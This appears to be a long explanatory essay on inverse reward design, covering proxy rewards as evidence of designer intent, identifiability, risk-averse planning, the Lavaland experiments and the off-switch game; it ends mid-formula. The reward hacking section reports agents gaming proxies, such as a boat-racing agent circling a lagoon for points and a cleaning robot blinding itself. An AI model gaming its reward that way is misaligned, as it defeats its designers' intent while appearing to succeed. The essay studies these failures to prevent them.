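# Whether human-designed training situations should be treated as evidence of human values

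## What counts as a human-designed situation, and why might only those be evidence of values?

An artificial agent that works for people needs some account of what they want. Often this is a reward function, a rule that scores each situation so that the agent can aim for a high total. Inverse reward design proposes that the agent treat this rule as evidence of what its designer wants in the situations the designer had in mind, and as little or no evidence about other situations.

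*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard illustration. Alice, an engineer, wants a robot named Rob to drive to a target location. She expects lawns and dirt paths, so she trains a perception system to recognise them and writes a reward that favours reaching the target quickly and keeping off the grass where possible. Her tests contain only grass and dirt, but Rob later encounters lava. The perception system has no category for lava, so its output there is meaningless and the reward computed from it is arbitrary. If that reward happens to be high, Rob drives into the lava. Alice would have penalised lava if she had thought of it.

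### Rewards, features and policies

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards, Rob's task is a Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states of the world, the agent's available actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, the reward function, and the number of steps available. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected total reward.

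Hadfield-Menell and colleagues build their rewards from features, which are measurable properties of a state or path, such as the number of grass cells crossed. The reward for a path ξ is the weighted sum r(ξ; w) = w · φ(ξ), where φ(ξ) lists the feature counts and w lists each feature's weight.

An invented example shows why lava is a problem. Suppose Rob loses 1 point for every cell it crosses and 2 more for every cell of grass. A six-cell route with three cells of grass scores −12 and a ten-cell route on dirt scores −10, so Rob takes the dirt. Now suppose lava is added as a feature, with a weight of zero in one reward function and −100 in another. No route on Alice's test map crosses lava, so both functions score every route identically and testing on that map cannot distinguish them. On another map, a five-cell shortcut crosses three cells of lava, and the first function scores it at −5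 while the second scores it at −305.

The true reward is the function that scores outcomes as Alice wants them scored, and Rob has no access to it. Alice writes down a proxy reward, which may differ from the true one. This gap is harder to close than ordinary ignorance about the world. Hadfield-Menell (2021) points out in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* that an agent with enough data can learn how its environment works, but data alone will not reveal the goal. The agent also needs an assumption about how people's goals relate to what they do, and the dispute about designed situations is largely over that assumption.

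### Three things that people design

In this literature, "designed" can describe three things that are easy to confuse. People design reward functions, as Alice did. They also set up or choose the situations in which they try out a reward, and these make up the training environment, as opposed to the deployment environment in which the agent later acts. And people shape the physical world, by laying paths and putting vases on tables, usually with no robot in mind. DeepMind (2020) counts both reward functions and environments as parts of a task specification. That describes engineering practice fairly, but the two play different roles as evidence.

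Inverse reward design treats the reward function as an observation and needs the training environment to determine what it is an observation about. That environment can be a set of options rather than a physical place. In an example from Hadfield-Menell's thesis, the owner of a coffee-making robot writes a proxy reward covering taste, cost and caffeine, and tests it on a set of options that includes only legal purchases. Taken literally, the proxy favours cheap beans from black-market producers. The owner's trials never included that option, so their success is not evidence that the owner would approve of it.

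*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, by Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), proposes using the state of the world as evidence. In their example, a different Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in the way. She has been moving around the room for some time, and the vase is still intact. Relatively few ways of moving around would have spared it, so she probably cares about it. Their algorithm, reward learning by simulating the past, works backwards from the present state to the preferences that could have produced it. Nobody arranged this room to instruct a robot, and Shah and colleagues note that the designer does not explicitly choose the starting state.

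Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, fit both kinds of evidence into one scheme. It treats each piece of human behaviour as a choice from a set of options, made roughly in line with the true reward. To learn from the choice, an agent has to know what the other options were and what behaviour each option stands for:

| Evidence | What else the person could have chosen | What each option stands for |
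|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | Other proxy rewards | The robot's behaviour under that proxy in the training environment |
| State of the world | Other states people could have left behind | The human histories that end in that state |

Only the first row includes the training environment. An agent that learns from the state of the world needs a model of the human past instead, whether or not anyone has ever tested a robot there.

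### The reward design problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) began the formal study of how to choose a reward by asking, in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, which reward function an agent should have when something other than reward measures its success. Their setting has a range of environments, a set of candidate reward functions, and a fitness function that scores the agent's whole history. The best reward function is the one that leads to the highest expected fitness when the agent learns in environments drawn from that range.

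In one experiment, Singh and colleagues simulated a creature living on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises by one for each step when it is not hungry. Water adds nothing to fitness directly, but a thirsty creature cannot eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Every function that beat the best purely fitness-based reward penalized thirst, and only a narrow range of penalties helped. Someone who read the winning reward as a statement of values would wrongly conclude that its designer cared about thirst for its own sake.

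Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, traced this effect to the limits of the agent. They built a foraging task in which reaching food could require looking eight steps ahead. Agents that planned fewer steps ahead did better with a bonus for actions they had not taken recently, but the bonus did not help agents that could plan all eight. A designer can therefore deliberately write a reward that differs from their goal, to compensate for the agent's limits.

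Hadfield-Menell and colleagues keep this framework but move the limitation to the designer, who can make mistakes. In their version, a reward design problem consists of a true reward, a model of the world in which the designer expects the agent to operate, a set of proxy rewards she could write, and a model of how the agent would behave under each. The designer tries to pick the proxy that makes the agent do well, by the true reward, in the world she expects. Inverse reward design infers the true reward from the proxy she chose and the world she expected. Researchers are still studying the forward problem. *RDA* (2026) restates it as a search for the reward whose resulting behaviour best fits an instruction given in text or video.

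The backward step assumes that a designer is more likely to write a proxy reward the better the resulting behaviour in the training environment scores on the true reward. This assumption is the reason for the restriction to designed situations. Alice judged her reward by what Rob did on grass and dirt, so his behaviour there reflects whatever care she took. The value her reward assigns to lava is a by-product that she never examined. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that two rewards that would produce similar behaviour in the training environment deserve equal credence, whichever one she wrote.

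They compare this with ordinary conversation. A listener who hears that some of the apples are red usually infers that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. The inference depends on what else the speaker could have said in that context. Likewise, Alice chose her reward for a world without lava, so we can't infer from it how she feels about lava.

So far this claim is only about written rewards. Showing that designed situations are the only evidence of human values would require a separate argument. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not draw that conclusion, and they regard their method as complementary to inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent infers a reward from demonstrations of good behaviour.

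### Side effects and reward hacking

This question is urgent because agents do badly when they take a faulty proxy at face value. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes two ways this happens, one of which is a negative side effect. This occurs when the objective covers one task and ignores the rest of the environment, which in effect expresses indifference to everything left out. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its path. The designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but there are also electrical sockets and walls, and she is unlikely to think of everything.

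Reward hacking occurs when the objective has an easy solution that meets its literal terms but defeats its purpose. A cleaning robot that earns reward for an environment free of messes might disable its own vision so that it sees no messes. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) gives the current textbook definition, in which the agent finds a policy that maximises the proxy reward while lowering the true one.

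OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed the score would reflect the aim. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

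Both failures can be understood in terms of designed situations. The lava example is a side-effect case because the training environment lacks a feature that matters. In hacking cases, features that were correlated in training stop being correlated later. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulate this with two sensors whose readings match for every kind of ground until lava appears. One sensor then registers the lava as grass and the other registers it as the target. They compare this to the boat race, where points and winning can be correlated while the designer is writing the reward.

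The comparison is imperfect because the lagoon was always in the game, and the agent found it in the same environment where it trained. The game's makers had created the lagoon, but nobody had checked what the score would encourage a learning agent to do there. A training environment can therefore contain situations that people designed but never checked in this way, so an agent that trusts a proxy everywhere in its training environment would keep circling the lagoon.

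Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) acknowledge in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that most reported reward hacking has been harmless and that designers can typically fix the objective afterwards. They worry about agents so capable that their first failure would be catastrophic.

### The positions

Researchers have drawn different conclusions about what an agent can learn from human designs, but some of these are compatible. For instance, Jeon and colleagues' scheme lets an agent combine a proxy reward with other kinds of evidence.

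- The written reward is valid everywhere. This is the default in reinforcement learning, where an agent simply maximises the function it has. The field's standard textbook, by Sutton and Barto, describes the reward signal as the way to tell an agent what one wants achieved.

- The written reward is evidence only about designed situations. Elsewhere the agent should remain uncertain about the true reward and act accordingly, which is the view behind inverse reward design.

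- Every state that people have shaped is evidence, whether or not anyone had a robot in mind. Shah and colleagues hold that a world in which people have been acting is already optimised for what they want. Amodei and colleagues had suggested something close to this when they wrote that the status quo may reflect human preferences.

- Human designs are too unreliable or too incomplete to settle what people value. On reliability, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, found that 53% of 30 expert practitioners wrote rewards that failed to encode a simple gridworld task, although they also take their results as support for treating rewards as observations. On completeness, Marklund and colleagues argue that a designer would have to supply an impractically large amount of information to make any fixed, outcome-based objective safe for a sufficiently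 capable agent.

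## How does inverse reward design infer values from a designed reward?

Inverse reward design assumes that designers tend to write proxy rewards that work well in training. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this Assumption 1 and use it to build a formula for the probability that a designer with a given true reward would write a given proxy. They then use Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence, to infer from the proxy Alice wrote the true rewards she might have had in mind.

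### From the designer's choice to the agent's belief

The agent starts with a set of possible reward functions, called the hypothesis space, and a prior probability for each. It also needs to know the reward design problem Alice faced, except for the true reward.

A robot that follows a particular proxy in the training environment will cross some average number of cells of each kind. Call these average feature counts φ̃. If Alice's true weights are w, this behaviour is worth w · φ̃ to her, and the probability that she writes the proxy is

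P(proxy | w) = exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w)

The rationality parameter β measures how reliably she picks a good proxy. When β is zero, she picks at random, and as β grows, she settles on the proxy whose behaviour is worth most to her. The normalising constant Z(w) adds up exp(β w · φ̃) over every proxy she could have written, so that the probabilities sum to one.

Psychologists and economists use the same exponential rule to model human choice. Jeon and colleagues derive it by supposing that a person settles for options that are, on average, within some margin of the best. The exponential rule is the most random way of choosing that fits this description, so it adds the fewest further assumptions. A wider margin means a lower β.

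Bayes' rule then gives the agent's revised belief, or posterior:

P(w | proxy) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w)

The weights Alice wrote down do not appear on the right-hand side and matter only through φ̃, the behaviour they cause in training. The true reward therefore need not be the same kind of function as the proxy. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) asked simulated designers only about simple weighted sums and still inferred a true reward with hundreds of interactions between features.

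### A worked example

Suppose a training map has two routes to the target. Path A crosses four cells of dirt, and path B crosses one cell of dirt and two of grass. For simplicity, the robot always takes the path with the higher score. Alice can choose between two proxies, written as weights on dirt, grass and lava. With (−1, −3, 0) the robot takes path A, and with (−3, −1, 0) it takes path B. Alice chooses (−1, −3, 0).

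The agent considers three candidate true rewards and gives them equal priors. With β = 1, the calculation comes out as follows:

| Candidate | Weights (dirt, grass, lava) | Value of A | Value of B | Probability of writing the proxy that leads to A | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | (−1, −3, 0) | −4 | −7 | 0.953 | 0.4998 |
| r2 | (−1, −3, −5) | −4 | −7 | 0.953 | 0.4998 |
| r3 | (−3, −1, 0) | −12 | −5 | 0.0009 | 0.0005 |

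The 0.953 entry for r1 is e⁻⁴ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁷). The priors are equal, so the posterior is each of the three probabilities divided by their total.

Alice's single choice almost rules out r3, because a designer who disliked dirt more than grass would have had to make a bad mistake to send the robot along path A. But the choice doesn't distinguish r1 from r2. Neither path touches lava, so every number in the calculation is the same for both, even though r1 has exactly the same weights as the reward Alice wrote.

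Trusting Alice more, by raising β, does not help distinguish r1 from r2 either. At β = 0 the posterior equals the prior, one third each. At β = 0.1 it is 0.388 for r1, 0.388 for r2 and 0.224 for r3. At very high β it approaches one half, one half and zero. Jeon and colleagues show that in this limit the model becomes a set of constraints, which a candidate meets only if it scores the observed behaviour at least as high as every alternative. If d is the weight on dirt and g the weight on grass, the constraint here is 4d ≥ d + 2g, or 3d ≥ 2g, which does not include the lava weight.

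The same inequality shows that we can learn little from the proxy even about terrain Alice did consider. With d = −1, any grass weight of −1.5 or lower satisfies it, so grass might be slightly unpleasant or a disaster. Mindermann and colleagues point out that the basic method learns only which proxy is best, which leaves open how Alice would rank the inferior behaviours.

### When is a situation informative?

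The tie between r1 and r2 is an example of partial identifiability. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) treats a source of data as a function f that takes a reward and returns the data a person with that reward would produce. Two rewards R₁ and R₂ are equivalent for that source if f(R₁) = f(R₂), in which case no amount of data from that source can distinguish them. The paper applies this definition to demonstrations and to comparisons between paths, but it also applies to proxies. Here f returns the probabilities of Alice's two possible proxies, which are 0.953 and 0.047 under both r1 and r2, so seeing more of her proxies for this map would give the agent no reason to prefer either reward.

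Skalse and colleagues call the ambiguity tolerable when all the equivalent rewards lead to the same result in the intended use. An agent that will only ever meet dirt and grass can ignore the difference between r1 and r2, because both score every path it could take the same way, but the difference becomes a problem on a map with lava.

The result changes if Alice's training map also includes a path C, which crosses one cell of dirt and one of lava, and she can write a third proxy that leads to it. Path C is worth −1 under r1, −6 under r2 and −3 under r3. If Alice again writes a proxy that sends the robot along A, the posterior is about 0.053 for r1, 0.947 for r2 and 0.0001 for r3. The robot takes the same route as before, but Alice has now passed up a shortcut that scores higher than A under r1. Only designed situations are informative in the sense that a proxy can shift belief between two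 candidates only if they differ on something the robot could have done in training.

An agent can still learn about lava from a map without lava, but only if its prior already links the value of lava to the values of dirt and grass. On the original map, the proxy doesn't change the ratio between the probabilities of r1 and r2. An agent that began by thinking r2 four times as probable as r1 would still think so afterwards. But the total probability that lava is penalized rose from one third to one half, because r3, which does not penalize lava, dropped out. Adding a fourth candidate, (−3, −1, −5), removes this effect, since the probability is then one half both before and after. The link between lava and the other terrain comes from whoever chose the prior, and Alice's proxy supplies no evidence for it.

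### Why the normalising constant is costly

Z(w) has only two terms in the original example, but in realistic problems it is the hard part of the calculation. Computing each term requires solving a planning problem to find how a robot would behave under one proxy. If a designer picks from ten values for each weight, there are 1,000 possible proxies with three weights and 10²⁰ with twenty. If the weights can take any real value, the sum becomes an integral.

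The agent can't leave out Z(w), because it differs between candidates. Z(w) measures how good the behaviour under all the available proxies would be by a candidate's own standard, so dividing by it corrects for candidates that score everything highly. For example, path A is worth 0 under a reward that gives zero to every cell, so the numerator is 1, compared with 0.018 for r1. Without Z(w), the agent would strongly favour this empty reward. But path B is also worth 0 under the empty reward, so Z(w) is 2 and the probability of Alice's proxy is 0.5, well below the 0.953 for r1.

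Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that adding the same amounts to the feature counts of every path leaves the posterior unchanged. If both routes began with ten extra cells of dirt, r1 would value them at −14 and −17. The gap would still be three points, and the probabilities depend only on the gap.

The posterior has its own normalising constant, a sum over the candidate true rewards, which is much easier to handle. Mindermann and colleagues note that it needs no further planning, and some algorithms avoid it altogether. The Metropolis algorithm, which Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan use in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), moves between candidates by comparing two at a time, so any constant common to both cancels. But Z(w) does not cancel, because it is different for each candidate. Statisticians call a model with this difficulty doubly intractable.

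### Two approximations

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer two ways around the problem. In one, the agent samples a limited number of weight vectors, works out the behaviour each would produce in training, and uses the sum of those terms in place of the full sum. It can store these behaviours and reuse them for every candidate.

They found that it helped to add one more term to the sum, for the behaviour that the candidate would produce if Alice had written it as the proxy. Hadfield-Menell's thesis suggests that this helps because the largest term in a sum of exponentials usually accounts for most of the total, and no available behaviour scores higher under a candidate than the one it produces. The thesis also corrects the formula in the 2017 paper, which omits the exponential from this extra term. Computing the extra term requires solving one new planning problem for each candidate.

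The path example shows what can go wrong without the extra term. If the sample contains only one proxy, and that proxy leads to A, the numerator and denominator for r3 are both e⁻¹². The probability of Alice's proxy is then 1, the same as for r1, because path B, the option that makes A a poor choice under r3, is not in the sample. Including r3's own behaviour adds path B to the sum, and the probability falls to 0.0009, compared with 0.5 for r1.

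The other approximation sums over paths instead of proxies:

Z(w) = (sum over all training paths ξ of exp(w · φ(ξ)))^β

This converts the problem into a form of inverse reinforcement learning that Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) developed for learning from demonstrations in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In their model, a person takes each path with a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. When β is a whole number, the new formula is the probability of β separate demonstrations whose average feature counts are φ̃. The agent therefore works out how a robot would behave in training under Alice's proxy, then treats that behaviour as if she had demonstrated it β times. It uses a larger β, and so counts more demonstrations, when it judges her to be better at designing rewards.

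At β = 1, this approximation is exact in the path example because one proxy leads to each path. At β = 2, the exact probability of Alice's proxy under r1 is 0.998, but the approximation gives 0.907. The 0.907 is the chance that someone who takes A 95.3% of the time will take it twice in a row.

The exact posterior and the path-based formula also differ when several proxies produce the same path. If three of Alice's four available proxies led to A, the exact posterior for r3 would rise from 0.0005 to 0.0014, because she would be more likely to choose one of them by mistake. The path-based result would stay the same, since the formula does not use the list of proxies. Neither approximation breaks the tie between r1 and r2, because lava is absent from both sums.

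### How this differs from learning from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from people's observed behaviour. Ziebart and colleagues collected satellite positioning data from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. They inferred how much the drivers disliked different kinds of road and turn, without asking them to write down what they cared about. On trips withheld from training, their model's predicted routes matched about 79% of the distance driven, compared with 72% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route. In inverse reward design, a person writes down what they care about as a reward, and a planning algorithm works out the behaviour.

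Although the agent reduces the proxy to behaviour, Hadfield-Menell argues that Alice cannot always give a demonstration instead, because people are often unable to produce the behaviour they want. No one can operate a robot arm with seven degrees of freedom by controlling its motors directly. People who demonstrate tasks on such arms usually give a series of waypoints and let a controller fill in the movement, which amounts to writing a sequence of small proxy rewards. A written reward lets Alice choose among behaviours she could not perform herself. Her job is also easier than a conventional reward designer's, because under inverse reward design her proxy has to work in only one environment.

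The ambiguity in the path example is an old problem in learning from demonstrations. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called it degeneracy: a large set of rewards can make the same observed behaviour optimal. They suggested choosing the reward that most sharply separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call the set of rewards that fit the evidence equally well the feasible set. Extra evidence can only shrink this set, because a reward has to fit all of it. They observe that most existing methods pick an arbitrary member of the set and treat it as the true reward. In the path example, that could mean choosing r1 and driving over lava. Inverse reward design avoids this by assigning r1 and r2 equal probability, but the agent still needs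 a planning method that accounts for the uncertainty.

A demonstration of path A would have left the same tie. At β = 1, one demonstration gives exactly the probabilities in the table. The limit to designed situations therefore applies to demonstrations as well as written rewards, since a demonstration on a map without lava is just as uninformative about lava. But a written reward appears to cover more situations, because Alice's proxy contains an explicit zero for lava.

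### Reading a reward as an utterance

The earlier comparison with a listener who hears about red apples also has a mathematical form. Linguists call such inferences pragmatic, and the standard probabilistic model of them is the Rational Speech Act framework. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, set it out in three layers, each of which has a counterpart in reward design:

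| Layer | In conversation | In inverse reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Literal interpreter | A listener who takes "blue" to mean any blue object | A robot that simply maximises the proxy |
| Chooser | A speaker who picks words by their effect on the literal listener | A designer who picks a proxy by its effect on the literal robot in training |
| Pragmatic interpreter | A listener who works back from the speaker's choice to the meaning | An agent that works back from the designer's choice to the true reward |

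Their example has a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker wants to pick out one of them with a single word: "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". For the blue circle, "circle" always succeeds with a literal listener and "blue" succeeds half the time, so the speaker says "blue" with probability one third. For the blue square, "blue" and "square" work equally well, so the speaker says "blue" with probability one half. A pragmatic listener who hears "blue" compares one half with one third and gives the blue square a probability of 0.6. The speaker's choice rule is exponential, like Alice's, with α in place of β.

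Robots that follow spoken instructions need the same kind of reasoning. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot told "Do not go into the water". Standing still would literally obey the instruction, but a person who wanted that would have said so. Jeon and colleagues show that their general scheme for learning from human choices, applied to language, is equivalent to the Rational Speech Act model.

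The model also shows why the agent should not take Alice's omission of lava as a sign that she does not mind it. A speaker's failure to say "circle" is evidence that she did not mean the circle, because the word would have served her better if she had. But on a map without lava, adding a lava penalty would not have served Alice any better, since the robot would have taken the same path. Scontras and colleagues also assume that speakers try to be brief. If Alice also prefers shorter reward functions, she has a reason to leave lava out no matter how much she dislikes it. On the map with path C, a proxy without the penalty would have sent the robot across the lava in front of her, so leaving it out would have been strong evidence that she did not mind lava.

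## What should an agent do where the designed situations tell it nothing?

Rob is left evenly split between r1, under which lava costs nothing, and r2, under which each cell of it costs 5 points, but he still has to choose a route. Suppose the deployment map offers a shortcut across one cell of dirt and one of lava, and a detour across four cells of dirt:

| Candidate | Probability | Shortcut | Detour |
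|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | 0.4998 | −1 | −4 |
| r2 | 0.4998 | −6 | −4 |
| r3 | 0.0005 | −3 | −12 |
| Average | | −3.5 | −4.0 |

An agent that maximises the average of the candidate rewards crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this is the same as planning with a single reward, the mean one. Here the mean weight on lava is about −2.5, so Rob would behave exactly like a robot whose designer had written −2.5 and was sure of it, and the uncertainty he had inferred would not affect what he does.

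The choice is still reasonable if these are the only candidates. If r2 penalised lava by more than 6 points, the detour would have the higher average reward. An averaging agent's caution about things nobody foresaw therefore depends on how severe a penalty its designers included in its hypothesis space, and how probable they made it.

### Planning for the worst case

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead use risk-averse planning, which means choosing plans that do acceptably under unfavourable candidate rewards and not only on average. Their agent samples candidates from the posterior, scores each route by its lowest reward under any of them, and takes the highest-scoring route. If the sample contains r1 and r2, the shortcut scores −6 and the detour −4, so Rob takes the detour.

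If r3 also gets into the sample, the detour's worst case drops to −12 and Rob drives over the lava. The evidence is about 2,000 to one against r3, but a single appearance is enough because the method ignores how probable each sampled candidate is. A sample of ten includes r3 about 0.5% of the time, and a sample of a thousand includes it about 38% of the time. A larger sample therefore makes Rob more likely to cross the lava, although it would normally improve an estimate. Very small samples can fail by missing r2. A sample of three does so about one time in eight, and then nothing in it counts against lava.

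Hadfield-Menell's thesis relates this to Value-at-Risk, the level that an outcome falls below with only some small probability. The worst of ten draws is on average near the ninth percentile of the possible rewards, and the worst of a thousand near the 0.1th. The sample size therefore determines how cautious the agent is, even if no one intended it to. An engineer could instead choose the percentile directly. A rule that ignores the least favourable 1% of Rob's belief would drop r3 and send him round by the dirt, but it would also ignore a one-in-2,000 chance of a real catastrophe.

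### One worst case per path or one per step

The calculation above scores a whole path under one candidate at a time. The alternative is to use the worst candidate at each time step, so that lava can be scored with r2 and dirt with r3. The shortcut then scores −8, lower than its score under any single candidate.

This extra pessimism is useful when the sample represents the posterior poorly. Suppose the map has both lava and ice, and the sample contains two candidates. One gives lava −5 points and ice +5, and the other reverses these scores. A path that crosses one cell of each scores 0 under both candidates, so it looks harmless when evaluated as a whole. Using the worst score at each step gives −10. Evaluating whole paths would reveal the danger only if the sample included a candidate that penalises both lava and ice.

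The step-by-step version is also easier to compute, because each cell has one fixed worst-case reward and an ordinary planning algorithm can handle that. The worst case for a whole path doesn't break down into rewards for single cells, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest using linear programming to find it.

### What the rewards are measured against

Another problem with worst-case planning is that it depends on where the zero of the reward scale lies. Rob can infer from the evidence how much better one path is than another under a given candidate, but not what either is worth in absolute terms. Averaging needs only those differences, whereas worst-case planning compares the total under one candidate with the total under another, and those totals may have no common scale. The detour scores −12 under r3 because r3 heavily penalizes all dirt, including the dirt route that Rob took in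 training.

Hadfield-Menell's thesis blames approximate inference for this, and argues that with perfect inference the differences would cancel out. In the path example, though, the posterior is exact and the choice still depends on the zero. The remedy is to subtract from each candidate's scores the value that the candidate gives to some common reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try three:

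- **The initial state.** Staying put is worth zero under every candidate, so the agent tends to stay where it is when its estimates vary widely. In the path example, staying put crosses no cells and already scores zero, so the numbers don't change.
- **The training feature counts.** The zero is the value of the behaviour that the proxy produced in training. Path A crossed four cells of dirt, so this adds 4 points to every score under r1 and r2, and 12 points under r3.
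- **Other paths.** The agent subtracts the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the path rewards on the map. This is close to the reward of the best path, so the result shows roughly how far each path falls short of the best one.

Applied to the shortcut and the detour, they give these worst cases:

| Reference point | Sample of r1 and r2 (shortcut, detour) | Choice | Sample with r3 added (shortcut, detour) | Choice |
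|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | −6, −4 | Detour | −6, −12 | Shortcut |
| Training feature counts | −2, 0 | Detour | −2, 0 | Detour |
| Other paths | −2.1, −3.0 | Shortcut | −2.1, −9.0 | Shortcut |

Comparing with the training feature counts removes the flip because the detour is identical to path A, so it scores zero under every candidate. Comparing with other paths sends Rob over the lava even without r3, because the detour is 3 points worse than the shortcut under r1 and only 2 points better under r2.

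A small change undoes the good result for the training feature counts. If the detour has five dirt cells instead of four, its worst case is −1 without r3 and −3 with it, and the flip returns. An agent that uses this reference point does best when deployment offers a path much like the ones it took in training.

### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their method on Lavaland, a simulated grid with target, dirt, grass and lava cells. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava.

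They first compared six planners, pairing each reference point with each way of taking the worst case. Taking the worst case at each time step made the biggest difference and was substantially more robust. The training feature counts were the best reference point. The researchers think this is because the training and test maps were similar, so the robot could usually still find a familiar kind of path. They expect the best choice to vary with the situation.

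The main experiment compared a robot that took its proxy literally with robots that used inverse reward design and risk-averse planning, and measured the fraction of runs in which each touched lava. In two of the four conditions, the robot had a feature for every kind of terrain, including lava. One of these tested side effects, and the other tested reward hacking, using the two sensors that disagree about lava. The robots using inverse reward design touched lava less often in both. But these conditions are artificial, as the researchers acknowledge, because a designer who failed to foresee lava would probably not have built a feature for it.

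In the other two conditions the terrain was latent. The robot received 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that differed between terrains, and nothing identified a cell as lava. The intended proxy gave +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and there were two ways of turning it into a reward:

- **Raw observations.** The researchers fitted a linear reward to 1,000 sampled observations of the familiar terrains. The results were much like those with known terrain. Many linear rewards over 50 numbers agree about the familiar terrains but disagree about lava, so worst-case planning steers clear of it.
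- **Classifier features.** The researchers trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, and attached the reward to the label. Every robot did much worse. The classifier has to give lava one of the three familiar labels, and there is a fair chance that it calls at least one lava cell on the map a target. The inference is also harder, because the robot has to explain behaviour planned over labels with a linear reward over the raw numbers.

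The classifier condition is the closest to Alice's situation in the original story.

In the known-terrain conditions, a program picked the proxy reward uniformly at random, and in the latent conditions the researchers set it themselves. The experiments therefore show how the method behaves once it has a proxy, but they do not test the assumption that people write proxies that work well in training. The measure also favors caution, since a robot that never left its starting cell would score perfectly.

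### Discounting uncertain rewards

A more recent method builds in caution without a set of candidate true rewards. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides the estimated value of each action by a number that grows with uncertainty:

score = μ / (1 + λ(aσₘ + bσₕ))

Here μ is the average estimate from several learners that start from different random settings, σₘ measures how much those learners disagree, and σₕ measures how much the annotators who rate the rewards disagree. The weights a and b balance the two kinds of disagreement, and λ sets the overall strength of the discount.

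Singha tested the method on grids with a goal worth 10 points and trap cells that give 4 points per visit but count against the true objective. On a ten-by-ten grid with three traps, a standard deep Q-learning agent made about 4,290 trap visits in the last 100 episodes, while the discounting agent made 274, or 93.6% fewer. In a separate comparison, an ordinary agent made 16.2 trap visits, one that measured both kinds of uncertainty without discounting made 13.5, and the full method made almost none. This fits the earlier point about averages, that an agent can measure its uncertainty and still ignore it when acting.

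However, the annotators were simulated, and Singha programmed one of them to rate the traps erratically, so their disagreement marked the traps by design. An agent using inverse reward design can be uncertain about lava without such disagreement.

The agent's caution also kept it from reaching the goal in some episodes. It averaged 1.23 points, whereas any episode that reached the goal within the 80-step limit would have earned at least 2 after step penalties. Singha presents the low reward as a sign that the agent was avoiding the traps, but also warns that the method could suppress useful exploration.

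The formula has its own problem, because its effect depends on where zero is set. Singha proves that uncertainty lowers an action's score when its estimated value is positive. When the value is negative, dividing it brings it closer to zero, so uncertainty raises the score. Under r1 and r2, the shortcut averages −3.5 with a standard deviation of 2.5. With Singha's settings (λ = 2 and a = 0.5) and no annotators, its score becomes −1.0 while the detour's stays at −4, so the discount strengthens the case for crossing the lava. If reaching the target added 10 points, the same formula would give the shortcut 1.9 and the detour 6, and Rob would take the detour.

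### Does caution have to be built in?

Risk-averse planning makes an agent avoid good surprises as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold. If gold was absent from training, Rob has no more evidence about it than about lava. Suppose the unfamiliar cell on the shortcut is equally likely to be worth +100 or −5. The shortcut then averages 46.5, but Rob still takes the detour because the shortcut's worst case is still −6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be key to dealing with misspecified objectives.

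Rohin Shah, a co-author of *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, thinks risk aversion should in principle be unnecessary, though engineers might still want it as a safety margin. In his view, an agent that accounts for its uncertainty about the reward when planning already has a reason to find out more before it acts.

The path example shows this. If Rob can ask Alice about lava, he takes the shortcut when she doesn't mind it, for a reward of −1, and the detour when she does, for −4. That averages −2.5, a point better than crossing without asking. An agent that simply maximises expected reward will therefore ask whenever asking lowers its reward by less than a point. It would also ask about the gold, and collect it if Alice approved.

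Hadfield-Menell's thesis proves a more general result with a model called the off-switch game. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. If the person always decides correctly, proposing is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

People also make mistakes, and the thesis gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. If the robot's belief about the value θ of its action is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from deferring is

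Δ = σ² E[π′(θ)] − |μ| P(C)

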